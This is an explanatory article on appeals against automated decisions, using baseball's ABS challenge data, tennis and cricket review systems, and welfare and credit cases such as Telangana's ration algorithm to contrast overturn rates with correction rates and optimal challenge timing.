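# Limited appeals against automated decisions: evidence from sport, welfare and credit on the reach of human oversight

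## How appeals against automated decisions work

An appeal is a person's request to have a decision affecting them checked, and changed if it is wrong. Courts and government departments have long heard appeals against the decisions of officials. People now also appeal against decisions in which software plays a part, such as who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a loan and which posts stay on a social media platform. In some sports, software is instead used to review the decisions of human officials. Often a decision is reviewed only if someone objects, and objections are limited by a quota, a fee, a deadline or the number of staff available to hear them. How many errors an appeal process corrects therefore depends on who objects and what they must spend or risk to do so, as well as on how good the reviewer is.

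### A pitch and a food ration

On April 1, 2026, the Baltimore Orioles were leading the Texas Rangers 8–3 and needed one more out to win. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, an umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above the base where the batter stands, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out. Evan Carter of Texas had two strikes when Baltimore's Albert Suárez threw a pitch that the umpire, Manny Gonzalez, called a ball. Baltimore's catcher, Samuel Basallo, challenged the call. According to KSL's *Baltimore's Samuel Basallo makes MLB's first game-ending robo-ump challenge* (2026), the replay showed most of the ball catching the upper outside corner of the zone. The call was changed to a third strike, which ended the game. The league's list, *Here are Major League Baseball's ABS firsts* (2026), records it as the first overturned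 call to end a game.

Basallo said afterwards that he thought his team had two challenges left and saw no point in saving them. Unused challenges expire when the game ends, so he risked almost nothing. Suárez, who threw the pitch, had not thought it was a strike.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian state of Telangana, appealed after she was refused a food ration. India's food security law entitles poor widows to a monthly ration, and Telangana checks who qualifies with Samagra Vedika, a system that merges government databases into a single profile of each person. Bee's husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who died of mouth cancer in 2021. The system confused him with Syed Hyder Ali, a car owner, and the authorities accepted the match, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center. Bee and two organisations helping her traced the car to its real owner. The Reporters' Collective's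 *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead* reports that officials then accepted the error but gave a different reason for refusing her. By the time of that report, she had been waiting for more than seven years and still had no ration.

Amnesty International (2024) describes reports of other people losing their benefits because the system had wrongly attributed assets such as cars to them. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000) reports that in April 2022 India's Supreme Court told Telangana to carry out field checks on 2.1 million ration cards the state had cancelled based on a computer algorithm. The court also told the authorities to deal quickly with cardholders' complaints.

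### Contestability and its neighbours

Researchers use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge or appeal an algorithmic decision. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft ethical principles for AI, which included contestability. The submitters disagreed about what contestability means but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. They thought it needed the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. European law already gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone, but it does not specify what form the review must take.

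Some computer scientists use the word differently, for software that lets an expert question and correct a model while working with it. For example, a therapist might question and correct a program that grades therapy sessions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, distinguish this from giving people affected by a decision a way to appeal it. Bee needed a way to appeal, and access to the model would have been of little use to her.

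An explanation would not have been enough either, because it shows how a decision came about, whereas an appeal tests whether the decision was right under the rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. A good account of the algorithm might have explained the rise, but the German regulator wanted to know whether the cheaper seats really had gone and whether each price band was still comparable with earlier years. Lufthansa showed both, and the regulator cleared it.

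Appeals still depend on explanations. Twelve Houston teachers and their union won a court case over dismissals based on a statistical score. The company that produced the score would not release its method, so the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the score.

Computer scientists also write about "recourse", meaning a list of changes a person could make to get a different result from the model, such as paying off a debt. Lyons and colleagues point out that this presumes the original decision was correct. Recourse would not have helped Bee, because her husband never owned the car she would have had to sell.

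Another safeguard is to have a human approve each decision before it takes effect, as Telangana did. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, officials there still had to verify applicants in person, but they first had to check whether the system approved the applicant. They could then follow its prediction or give reasons and evidence for departing from it, so disagreeing took more work than agreeing. Advance approval covers every case, including those of people who would never complain, but the official has no particular reason to suspect the rare file that is wrong. Someone who appeals after a decision often knows exactly what the error is.

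Routine monitoring examines decisions in bulk, whether or not anyone has objected. Lyons and colleagues recommend audits to find faults, such as bias against a group, that reviewers may miss when they look at one case at a time. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that checking every decision against an organisation's rules could slow the system considerably and cost a lot, and that it may be cheaper to check only contested decisions and pay the penalties for any violations found. This is probably cheaper for the organisation, but it leaves the people harmed by errors to find them, and any errors they miss go uncorrected.

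### Who may challenge what in three sports

Major League Baseball brought the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) into its regular season in 2026. Human umpires still call every pitch. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds and without help from anyone else, including the manager. Cameras track each pitch, and if the system's ruling differs from the umpire's, the system's ruling stands. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026).

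The league had also tried letting the machine call every pitch. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which only 8% of players and coaches wanted this, while 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred umpires alone. Part of the reason is that catchers are skilled at receiving borderline pitches so that they look like strikes, and full automation would make that skill worthless. Fans' views are less clear. In the same survey, 23% of fans chose full automation, but the league's guide reports 69% in favour in a spring 2025 survey, when the alternative was keeping human umpires.

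In tennis, a player whose shot lands out loses the point, and line judges and an umpire traditionally make that call. At tournaments that use the challenge system, a player who disagrees with a call can ask for a ball-tracking replay, and keeps the challenge if the replay shows they were right. Players are allowed only a few incorrect challenges per set. Many leading tournaments have now replaced line judges with cameras that call every ball, so players have no human line calls to challenge.

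Cricket has the most elaborate arrangement. An umpire on the field decides whether a batter is out, which can depend on whether the bat touched a ball that a fielder then caught, or whether the ball would have hit the wooden stumps behind the batter if the batter's leg had not been in the way. Under the Decision Review System (DRS), a batter given out may ask for a review, as may the fielding captain when the umpire rules the batter not out. Another umpire, away from the field, then checks replays, sound and ball-tracking. Each side may make a small number of unsuccessful reviews per innings (one side's turn at batting). A person still announces the result, but on most disputed points that person is reading a machine's measurement.

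### What sport cannot stand in for

The main limit of the comparison is that the human and machine roles are reversed. In the sports challenge systems, a human makes the first decision, which stands unless somebody appeals, and a machine reviews it. In welfare and credit, a machine often decides or recommends, and a human reviews. Wang and colleagues note that researchers studying human oversight usually assume that people have the final say, whereas in ABS the algorithm's decision is final. Some arrangements fall in between. Britain's welfare department is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

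So the sports records are good evidence about which decisions people contest, how well they choose, and how a limit changes their choices, but not about whether a caseworker will overrule a computer. Baseball's reviewer has no workload to protect and no earlier decision of its own to defend, whereas Bee's reviewers were officials of the same government that had refused her.

Sport also has an agreed measurement of the right answer. The baseball rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional space that depends on how the batter stands, but the ABS zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league took seven years to settle on this zone. An earlier version at the front of the plate counted some dropping curveballs as strikes, and umpires told the league that nobody would believe those calls. A "wrong call" in baseball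 is therefore one that departs from a measurement the participants have come to accept, which is enough to allow errors to be counted.

Nobody has a comparable instrument for deciding whether a household is poor enough to receive a ration. Records showed who owned the car, but Bee's eligibility depended on several judgements at once, so officials could concede the point about the car and still refuse her.

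The parties also differ in two ways. First, baseball players get a lot of practice, with roughly 160 called pitches a game, judging by the league's figures from its 2025 trial. Second, the opponents are equals. Both teams have the same challenges, and since a wrong call that helps one side hurts the other, someone on the field nearly always has both a motive and the right to appeal. When a government wrongly refuses a benefit, the only person with a motive to appeal is the claimant, who may be ill, poor or unaware of the mistake. Someone wrongly granted a benefit has no reason to complain, and the department looks for the error with resources no claimant has.

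### Where the scarcity sits

Every appeal process has an appeal budget, a limit on how many appeals people can make or reviewers can hear. The limit can come from the rules, the expense or effort of appealing, or the reviewers' capacity.

Baseball limits the number of challenges. The only penalty for an appeal is losing the challenge, which happens only if the player is wrong. The capacity to review appeals hardly matters, because the machine has already measured the pitch. In the 2025 trial, a challenge took 13.8 seconds on average, and all the challenges in a game together took less than a minute.

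For people contesting a benefit decision or a deleted post, the obstacle is more often the time and effort of appealing than a quota on appeals. They spend that time and effort whether they win or lose, and some never find out how to begin. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to, although no quota prevented them. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply.

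When appeals need human review, the number of reviewers limits how many an agency can handle. At ten households a day, one official would need 210,000 working days to check the 2.1 million cards in the Supreme Court's order to Telangana. An agency that made appeals free and easy without hiring more reviewers would replace the barriers to appealing with a queue.

The reasons for not appealing also depend on where the limit applies. A baseball team spreads its challenges over a game and may let a doubtful call pass to save a challenge for later. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) lists 423 challenges in first innings and 591 in ninth innings during the first two and a half months of the 2026 season. In 9% of cases, a team made no challenges in a whole game. A claimant usually has only one decision to contest, so she has no reason to save an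 appeal. If she does not appeal, the decision may have been right, or she may have found the process too slow, too costly or too obscure to try. An agency cannot tell which from a low number of appeals. Even a high success rate leaves out every error that nobody contested, as does the 54% of 10,557 challenges that Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports for baseball's full season.

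### The choices a designer has to make

Anyone setting up an appeal process has to settle six things:

1. Number. How many appeals may a person make, and does a successful one use up the allowance?
2. Cost. What does the appellant pay in money, time or lost chances, and does a person who wins get any of it back?
3. Time. How long does the person have to appeal, and does the decision take effect in the meantime? Two seconds is enough for a catcher who has just watched the pitch. A claimant may need weeks to find out whose car it was.
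4. Information. What does the person learn about the decision? Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues take as a model, lets people with a right of appeal request a statement of the findings, the evidence and the reasons.
5. Reviewer. Who looks at the case again, and how much of it may they reopen? An algorithm that reviews its own output may simply repeat it.
6. What follows a reversal. Some Australian review bodies can make a fresh decision, while courts can only send the case back to the original decision-maker. Baseball's umpires let stand whatever the wrong call did not affect, so a runner who stole a base during an overturned pitch can keep it. In Telangana, officials corrected the fact and kept the refusal.

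## Measuring how many errors appeals correct

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes, is the easiest figure to produce because an appeals office can calculate it from its own case files. Measuring how well appeals protect people requires the correction rate, which is the share of all wrong decisions, appealed or not, that are corrected. That rate depends on how many wrong decisions nobody appealed, and the office has no files on those.

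### How errors escape

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 decisions in a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. Of these errors, 1,000 favour the person concerned, for instance by granting a benefit to someone who does not qualify. The recipient has no reason to object, and the taxpayers who bear the cost have no standing to appeal against another person's award, so these errors never reach the appeal process.

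The other 4,000 errors go against the person concerned, and half of those people notice. The rest may assume that the rules exclude them, or may never learn that the agency relied on a false record. A fifth of the 2,000 people who notice then appeal, which makes 400 appeals against wrong decisions. The other 1,600 may resemble the social media users in Sarah Myers West's survey who did not know how to appeal or expected no reply. Reviewers make mistakes too, and in this example they uphold 80 of the 400 wrong decisions and correct 320. Bismillah Bee's appeal failed at this last stage.

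Suppose another 80 people appeal against correct decisions and all lose. The agency has then heard 480 appeals and changed 320 decisions, an overturn rate of 67%. It has corrected 320 of its 5,000 errors, a correction rate of 6.4%.

The agency gets 95% of its decisions right, but 4,600 of its 5,000 errors never reached a reviewer. Someone who saw only the 67% could wrongly conclude that most of the agency's decisions are wrong, or that appeals catch most of the errors.

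The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the agency simplifies its forms, so that twice as many people with good cases appeal, along with many more people whose cases are bad. Or suppose it makes appealing so laborious that only people with overwhelming evidence bother:

| | Appeals against wrong decisions | Successful appeals | Appeals against correct decisions | Overturn rate | Correction rate |
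|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 | 320 | 80 | 67% | 6.4% |
| Easier to appeal | 800 | 640 | 480 | 50% | 12.8% |
| Harder to appeal | 200 | 190 | 10 | 90% | 3.8% |

The agency with the 90% overturn rate corrects the fewest errors. Its high rate mostly reflects how few people got through.

The correction rate is the product of the shares that survive each stage, here 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4%, so one weak stage keeps the whole rate low. If the other stages stayed the same, perfect reviewers would raise the rate only to 8%. It would rise to 12.8% if every harmed person noticed the error, and to 32% if everyone who noticed appealed. An agency that spends its money on better reviewers may therefore be improving the stage that has the least effect on the correction rate.

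The stages are less independent in practice than in this calculation. People with the clearest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the next few hundred appellants would win less often than the first 400. The example also leaves out reviewers who reverse correct decisions. If they wrongly allowed 20 of the 80 unfounded appeals, the overturn rate would rise to 71%, and the agency would have made 20 new errors while correcting 320.

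### Counting wrong calls in baseball

Players made 10,557 challenges in baseball's 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them changed the call, according to the Associated Press. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers made only 92 of the 4,452 challenges that Baseball Reference counted in the first two and a half months of the season.

An overturn rate is a poor measure of how many errors a person gets corrected, as two catchers' records show. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the highest success rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges, at 81%. Milwaukee's William Contreras won only 57% of his, but he led all catchers in both challenges, with 185, and successes, with 105. By the league's estimate, his challenges also prevented more runs than any other catcher's. The 81% alone doesn't show whether Realmuto judged pitches better or left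 more doubtful calls unchallenged.

Overturn rates also vary with what is at stake. On a full count, when the batter has three balls and two strikes, the next call either puts him out or sends him to first base. *The Anatomy of a Missed Call*, an analysis by the small independent baseball site Called Third, estimates that a wrong call then matters about seven times as much as one on the first pitch to a batter. According to Baseball Reference, players won 38% of their full-count challenges and 59% of those on first pitches. Players are probably more willing to make a doubtful challenge when success would be worth more, so the 38% is poor evidence that challenges work badly on full counts.

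The success rate does not always fall when teams challenge more, though. The Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that batters won their challenges more often.

Estimating a correction rate requires a count of the wrong calls that players let stand, and baseball's tracking cameras make that count possible. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that umpires got 92.83% of calls right in 2025, the last season without challenges, which left 10.9 wrong calls a game. Called Third applied the ABS zone to 379,155 pitches from the same season and also found 10.9 wrong calls a game.

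FanGraphs expected challenges to correct 2.1 of those errors a game, and the season's actual total works out at about 2.3. The correction rate was therefore roughly 21% of the previous year's 10.9 errors a game, while the overturn rate was 54%. The true correction rate for 2026 was probably somewhat higher, because umpires called fewer pitches outside the zone as strikes that year and so left fewer errors to correct.

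Even in baseball, the number of errors depends on how they are counted. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains how a site that grades umpires changed its method for 2026. It used to count only near-certain errors, since nobody had settled where the zone's edge lay. It now applies the ABS zone with no tolerance, and its early analysis suggested that this change alone would add 1.5 errors per 100 calls. At roughly 160 called pitches a game, that is more than two extra errors, even if umpires make the same calls. The stricter count would therefore lower the correction rate even if players challenged calls just as well as before. The site grades calls as they stood before any challenge, which is what a correction rate needs. An agency that counted errors only after appeals had removed some would understate how many it had made.

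A plain count also gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each wrong call by its effect on the runs a team could expect to score, using 983 games from the second half of the 2026 season. Correcting every call worth correcting would have gained the two teams a combined 1.347 runs a game, and players recovered 0.452 of that, or about a third. This is higher than the fifth of errors corrected by number, which is weak evidence that players concentrate on calls that matter, because the two figures are based on errors from different seasons. The paper also calculates a challenge strategy that would have recovered about 19% more value than the players did, while winning only 43.8% of challenges compared with the players' 54.7%.

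### Which wrong calls players contest

Two of the ways an error could go uncorrected in the invented agency rarely apply in baseball. Almost every wrong call harms a side that may challenge it. The main exceptions are when a team has used up its challenges and when the league bars challenges because a player who is not normally a pitcher is pitching. A reviewer also cannot wrongly uphold a call, because the machine's measurement defines the right answer. Most uncorrected errors must therefore remain because players don't notice them or choose not to challenge them.

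Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined these choices in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, using data up to August 24, 2026. Of the 146,725 calls that went against a side with at least one challenge left, players challenged 7,381, or 5%. The league publishes a similar figure, which Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* calls the "challenge rate". Most of the calls in its denominator were right and should not have been challenged, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that challenges corrected.

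It is more useful to look only at the calls that the machine would have reversed. Lee and colleagues measured how far each pitch was from the edge of the strike zone and how often players challenged at each distance. When the call was wrong by one to three inches, batting sides challenged about 19–30% of the time and fielding sides about 31–65%. Three inches is roughly the width of a baseball, so these were not the closest calls of the game. Called Third found that umpires were right only 60% of the time on pitches within half an inch of the edge. Players challenged more often as the error grew, but batters let most of these calls stand even when they had a challenge left.

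Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found a similar gap between the two sides with a different method. By their measure of value, fielding sides recovered about 42% of what they could have gained from challenges and batting sides about 26%. Catchers also win more of their challenges than batters do, so the group with the higher overturn rate also corrects more of the errors against it. One possible explanation is that a catcher watches the ball all the way into his glove, while a batter has just been deciding whether to swing. The two sides may also differ in when they start thinking about a challenge and in how much they value a reversal. Lee and colleagues say their measurements cannot separate these explanations.

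The researchers also asked what players were responding to. They estimated the chance of a reversal for each opportunity with two models. One used the pitch's exact location as it crossed the zone, and the other used only information available to a player at the moment of decision. They fitted both models on earlier months and applied them to the following month, so neither was fitted to the calls it predicted.

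Challenge rates followed the second model's estimates much more closely. Across the middle of the probability range, the rate varied by about 21 percentage points with the estimate based on observable information, but by only about 6 points with the estimate based on exact location. The method may explain some of this difference. Exact location settles nearly every case, so a model that uses it should give middling probabilities only to pitches very near the edge, which no player can tell apart by eye. The result still fits the simple explanation that people contest the errors they can see, but that explanation is incomplete, because players also did not challenge many calls when the observable evidence strongly favoured a reversal.

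One possible reason teams didn't challenge more calls is that they were saving their challenges. If so, a team with one challenge left should have been more cautious than a team with two when the evidence was equally good. Lee and colleagues found little difference, except that teams with two challenges contested calls somewhat more often when a reversal already looked likely. Fear of using up the last challenge therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure to challenge, although teams with two left might also have been holding back.

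The players have close to ideal conditions for noticing an error. They are professionals, they see the disputed event from a few feet away, and they can appeal by tapping their heads. Most people who receive an official decision see only its result, so they are unlikely to notice a larger share of errors than the players do, except where the mistake concerns something they know well, as Bee knew that her husband had never owned a car.

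### When only one side can appeal

An umpire can make two kinds of error, and each harms a different team. Called Third counted 6.3 pitches a game in 2025 that umpires called balls but that were strikes under the ABS zone, which hurt the fielding team. Umpires called another 4.6 pitches a game strikes when they were balls, which hurt the batting team. Both teams can challenge calls, so challenges correct both kinds of error. Baseball Reference counted 978 successful challenges by batters and 1,395 by catchers and pitchers in the first two and a half months of 2026.

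If the league had let only batters challenge, a perfect set of challenges could have corrected at most 4.6 of the 10.9 errors a game, or 42%, at 2025's error rates. Every reversal would have turned a strike into a ball. Umpires' errors already favoured batters on balance, so the challenges would have widened that imbalance while making the calls more accurate overall. The published overturn rate would not have shown this.

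Appeals over benefits and loans work much like the batters-only version. Nobody appeals against a benefit or loan they should not have received, so reversals turn refusals into grants and almost never the other way round. In the invented agency, 4,000 errors went against people and 1,000 went in their favour. After the appeals, 3,680 of the errors against people and all 1,000 in their favour remain. Even if every harmed person had noticed, appealed and won, appeals would have corrected only 80% of the errors.

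There are good reasons to limit the right of appeal to the person harmed. A wrongly refused ration can leave a household hungry, while the cost of a wrongly granted one is spread over many taxpayers. A state that let neighbours appeal against each other's benefits would also invite malice and intrusion. But this limit means that an agency cannot use its appeals record to estimate how many people it wrongly accepts. It has to look for those errors itself, for example by checking a random sample of its decisions.

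Lenders can detect some of their errors without appeals, because some borrowers they should have rejected stop paying. They get no such signal about applicants they should have accepted, because a rejected applicant never has the chance to repay. Unless that person appeals, the lender may go on counting the refusal as a loss it avoided.

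## Deciding when to use a limited challenge

A player who thinks a call is wrong can still be right to let it stand, because a failed challenge may leave none for a worse mistake later. Researchers have worked out when players should challenge in baseball and tennis, and have compared their answers with what players do.

### The rule for challenging

Let q be the probability that a challenge would succeed, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it fails. In both sports a player who wins a challenge keeps it, so success costs him nothing. He gains G with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q, and should challenge when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

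qG > (1 − q)L

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives qG > L − qL. Adding qL to both sides gives q(G + L) > L, and therefore:

q > L / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is how confident a player must be that the call was wrong for a challenge to be worthwhile. If the correction and the lost challenge are worth the same, he needs more than 50% confidence. If the correction is worth four times as much, he needs more than 20%, and if it is worth a quarter as much, he needs more than 80%. So a player may be right to challenge a call that was probably correct or to accept one that was probably wrong.

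L is the challenge's option value, which is the value of keeping it to correct a possible later error. The challenger loses L only if the challenge fails, whereas a benefit claimant spends time and effort on an appeal whether she wins or loses.

### Finding the cost of a failed challenge

G depends on the call in dispute, while L depends on all the calls still to come and on how well the team would use its remaining challenges. Dynamic programming finds L by working backwards from the end of the game.

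In a simple invented game, every correction is worth 0.2 runs. The player gives half of the disputed calls an 80% chance of reversal and the other half a 30% chance. At the last disputed call, a saved challenge has no further use, so L is zero and the player should challenge in either case. His average chance of success is 55%, which makes a challenge at that point worth 0.11 runs.

At the call before that, a team with one challenge would lose those 0.11 runs if the challenge failed. The player therefore needs a confidence of 0.11 / (0.2 + 0.11), or 35%, so he should challenge the 80% call but not the 30% call. He gets the 80% call half the time, and challenging it adds 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.138 runs compared with waiting. With two calls to come, the challenge is worth 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.138 = 0.179 runs. One call earlier, L is therefore 0.179 runs, and the required confidence rises to 47%.

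The same steps for a team with two challenges give much lower figures:

| Disputed calls left, including this one | Confidence needed with one challenge | Confidence needed with two challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 17% |
| 2 | 35% | Any chance |
| 1 | Any chance | Any chance |

L falls towards the end because fewer calls remain that the team could challenge. It is higher when the team has only one challenge left, because losing it rules out any later challenge, whereas losing one of two matters only if the team would later have needed both.

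Pipping-Gamón and colleagues did this calculation for real baseball. They used 1,442 games from the first half of the 2026 season to estimate which calls a team could still expect at each stage of a game and what correcting them would be worth. A team draws on the same challenges when batting and fielding, so a batter who fails may deprive his catcher of a challenge. With nobody out in the first inning, a home batter who could gain 0.10 runs needs to be about 47% confident that the call is wrong if his team has two challenges left, and 61% if it has one. Those percentages imply that the lost challenge is worth about 0.09 runs in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Both values shrink as the game goes on.

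The league publishes a simpler version in Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, where L is always 0.2 runs, whatever the inning and however many challenges remain. Under this formula, a player who could gain 0.3 runs needs 40% confidence, and one who could gain 0.10 runs needs 67%. The second threshold is higher than Pipping-Gamón and colleagues would set even for a first-inning batter using his team's last challenge. If their estimates are right, the league's formula makes players too cautious, especially late in the game. However, it is easy to remember, which helps when a player has two seconds to decide.

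### Two pitches in the first inning

The researchers estimated G using scoring records from 2023 to 2025. They sorted game situations into 288 combinations of runners, outs, balls and strikes, and estimated how many runs a team could expect in the rest of the inning from each one. The gain from a reversal is the difference in expected runs between the situation after a ball and the situation after a strike.

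Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals came to bat against the Dodgers with two outs and runners on first and second base. On a full count, the umpire called a third strike on a pitch that tracking data place about 2.4 inches outside the zone. Marte didn't challenge, and the inning ended. A reversal would have sent him to first base and left runners on all three bases, which was worth 0.782 runs more than the end of the inning. A failed challenge would have lost his team 0.090 runs in later corrections. A challenge was therefore worthwhile if he thought the chance of a reversal was above 0.090 / (0.782 + 0.090), or 10.3%.

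Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds also batted in a first inning with two outs, but nobody was on base. He challenged a strike call on the first pitch and won. Starting with one ball instead of one strike was worth only 0.032 runs, while a failed challenge would have lost his team 0.085. He therefore needed to be 72.6% confident that the call was wrong.

Marte probably could not have been sure about his pitch, because umpires get most strike calls right and batters judge location imprecisely. Under the researchers' model, even a batter who perceived this pitch exactly where it was should have put the chance of reversal at only 39%. A challenge would still have been justified, because its expected gain was 0.31 runs and its expected loss was 0.05. The researchers estimate that about 95% of the impressions a batter might have formed of Marte's pitch would have justified a challenge, compared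 with fewer than 1% for Lowe's.

Lowe may have been unusually certain, in which case he was right to challenge. His success alone doesn't settle it.

### How much better baseball players could have done

The researchers then applied their policy, unchanged, to 983 games played after the mid-season break. Players in those games had challenged 4,516 of the 143,126 calls that the rules and the tracking data allowed the researchers to assess.

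Tracking data don't show where a player thought a pitch went, so the researchers modelled each player's impression as the true distance from the edge of the zone plus a random error. They estimated the size of the error from how gradually players' challenge rates rose as calls became more clearly wrong. If players judged pitches perfectly, the rate should jump at the edge of the zone, so a gradual rise suggests imprecise judgement. The typical error was an estimated 2.9 inches for batters, about the width of the ball, and 1.8 inches for the fielding side.

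| Per game, both teams combined | Players' actual choices | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered per successful challenge | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Total runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows how the policy would have changed the number of successful and failed challenges. Players won about 2.5 challenges a game and lost 2.1. Under the policy they would have won 2.7 and lost 3.5, so most of the additional challenges would have failed. The extra failures are worth accepting because the policy directs challenges towards calls that matter more. Batters account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement, which fits their greater reluctance to challenge.

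Teams disagree about whether to play this way. According to Mahoning Matters, Minnesota's hitters challenged more than twice as often as Boston's, and Mike Rabelo, a Minnesota coach, called it a "use-or-lose-it situation". The Arizona Diamondbacks were more selective. At the same point in the season, they had the league's highest success rate, 63%, but ranked 22nd in calls overturned.

A perfect observer, who knew exactly where every pitch had gone, could have recovered 1.347 runs a game. Players recovered a third of that, and even the recommended policy would have recovered only 40%. Better choices about when to challenge, with the same eyesight and quota, would therefore have closed about a tenth of the gap between the players and the perfect observer.

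The rest is harder to explain. The perfect observer never loses a challenge and so never runs out, so the comparison removes both the players' poor view and the quota. Separating the two effects would require an estimate of what players with ordinary eyesight could recover with unlimited challenges, which the study does not report. A league considering a third challenge therefore could not use the 1.347 runs to predict how much it would help.

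The players' errors are also difficult to interpret because a batter who misjudged a pitch looks the same in the data as one who judged it correctly but hesitated. The researchers' policy does not reduce this combined error, so players who learned to judge pitches better, or to act more consistently on what they saw, could recover more than 0.536 runs.

Runs also do not translate directly into wins. Marte's 0.782 runs would count the same in a tied game as in one his team was losing by ten. The researchers kept the recorded sequence of pitches fixed, although a reversed call would often have changed what happened next.

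### Why tennis players appear to do so well

The baseball researchers took their rule from *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012). In the tennis version, G is how much winning the disputed point would raise a player's chance of winning the match, and L is how much losing a challenge would lower it. The study covered 35 men's tournaments from 2006 to 2008, most of which allowed two failed challenges per set. Players made 2,784 challenges, on 2.6% of the points in matches with at least one challenge. They won 38% of the 2,008 challenges in the main sample.

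The researchers had no record of the calls that players let stand, so they inferred how willing players were to challenge from the success rate of their challenges. A player who challenges only when he is nearly certain should win most of his challenges, and one who takes slimmer chances should win fewer. The inference is valid only if close calls are equally common and equally hard to judge throughout a match.

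Success rates varied roughly as the rule predicts. Players won 56% of their challenges when either player led 40–0 and the point mattered little, but 33% at 40–40. They won 41% early in a set and 35% late in one. They also won less often with two challenges left than with one, after the researchers allowed for the importance of the point and the time remaining.

The value of saving a challenge for later falls quickly as a tennis set goes on. At the average challenged point, about 28 points remained in the set. The researchers roughly calculated that a player with one challenge left at that stage had a 45% chance of facing another close call before the set ended. With six points remaining, the chance was 12%.

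Abramitzky and colleagues used a model of a whole match to estimate that perfect timing of challenges would raise a player's chance of winning by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Players achieved 97% of that gain. Under different assumptions about how often close calls occur and how confident players are, that share ranged from 89% to almost 100%.

Players still challenged less often than they should have. One possible reason is the embarrassment of a failed challenge. A BBC analyst mocked Marat Safin for challenging a serve at Wimbledon that had landed almost 40 centimetres inside the line. Their caution did players little harm, however, because the exact timing of challenges hardly matters in tennis. The researchers found that a player who challenged every close call until he ran out would also do quite well.

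Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating sets in which each player may make three failed challenges. A player ran out of challenges and then missed a chance to correct a call about once in 320 sets. When players challenged nearly twice as often and somewhat more accurately, this happened about once in 54 sets. Missing such a chance can matter a lot, but it happens so rarely that players have little to gain from saving challenges.

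Other models suggest that challenges are worth more. Clarke and Norman (2012), in *Optimal challenges in tennis*, calculated that the best strategy could raise a player's chance of winning an otherwise even five-set match to 59%. Abramitzky and colleagues put the figure at about 53%, but most of their matches were shorter. Clarke and Norman also advise players to challenge more aggressively late in games and sets, and when the opponent is ahead. However, Nadimpalli and Hasenbein (2013), in *When to challenge a call in tennis*, found some scores at which very weak and very strong players should not challenge at all.

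Tennis players achieved 97% of the best result possible for someone with the same imperfect eyesight and the same quota of challenges. Baseball players recovered a third of the value available to a perfect observer. Because the benchmarks differ, these figures don't show that tennis players are three times as good at using challenges. Measured against the recommended policy instead, baseball players achieved 0.452 of a possible 0.536 runs, or 84%.

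Even 84% and 97% are not strictly comparable. The baseball researchers could check every pitch, including those nobody challenged. The tennis researchers had to assume how many reversible calls there were and how confident players felt about them, and they based one important assumption on just 37 challenges at the ends of sets, of which 11 succeeded. If players often fail to suspect wrong calls, the tennis benchmark omits those errors. The baseball figure is also measured in runs and the tennis figure in chances of winning, so an error in a hopelessly one-sided match would keep its full value in the first but count for almost nothing in the second. The 97% is therefore evidence that tennis players choose well among the calls they doubt, not that they correct 97% of wrong calls.

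### Challenges about to expire

If players value a challenge less as the game runs out, they should accept worse odds in the last innings and lose more often. Baseball Reference's counts from the first two and a half months of 2026 show this pattern, most clearly for teams that still had both challenges:

| Inning | Challenges with two left | Overturned | Challenges with one left | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
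| 1–3 | 1,110 | 59.2% | 106 | 58.5% |
| 4–6 | 1,114 | 54.4% | 327 | 57.8% |
| 7 | 376 | 55.6% | 178 | 57.9% |
| 8 | 312 | 43.6% | 254 | 52.4% |
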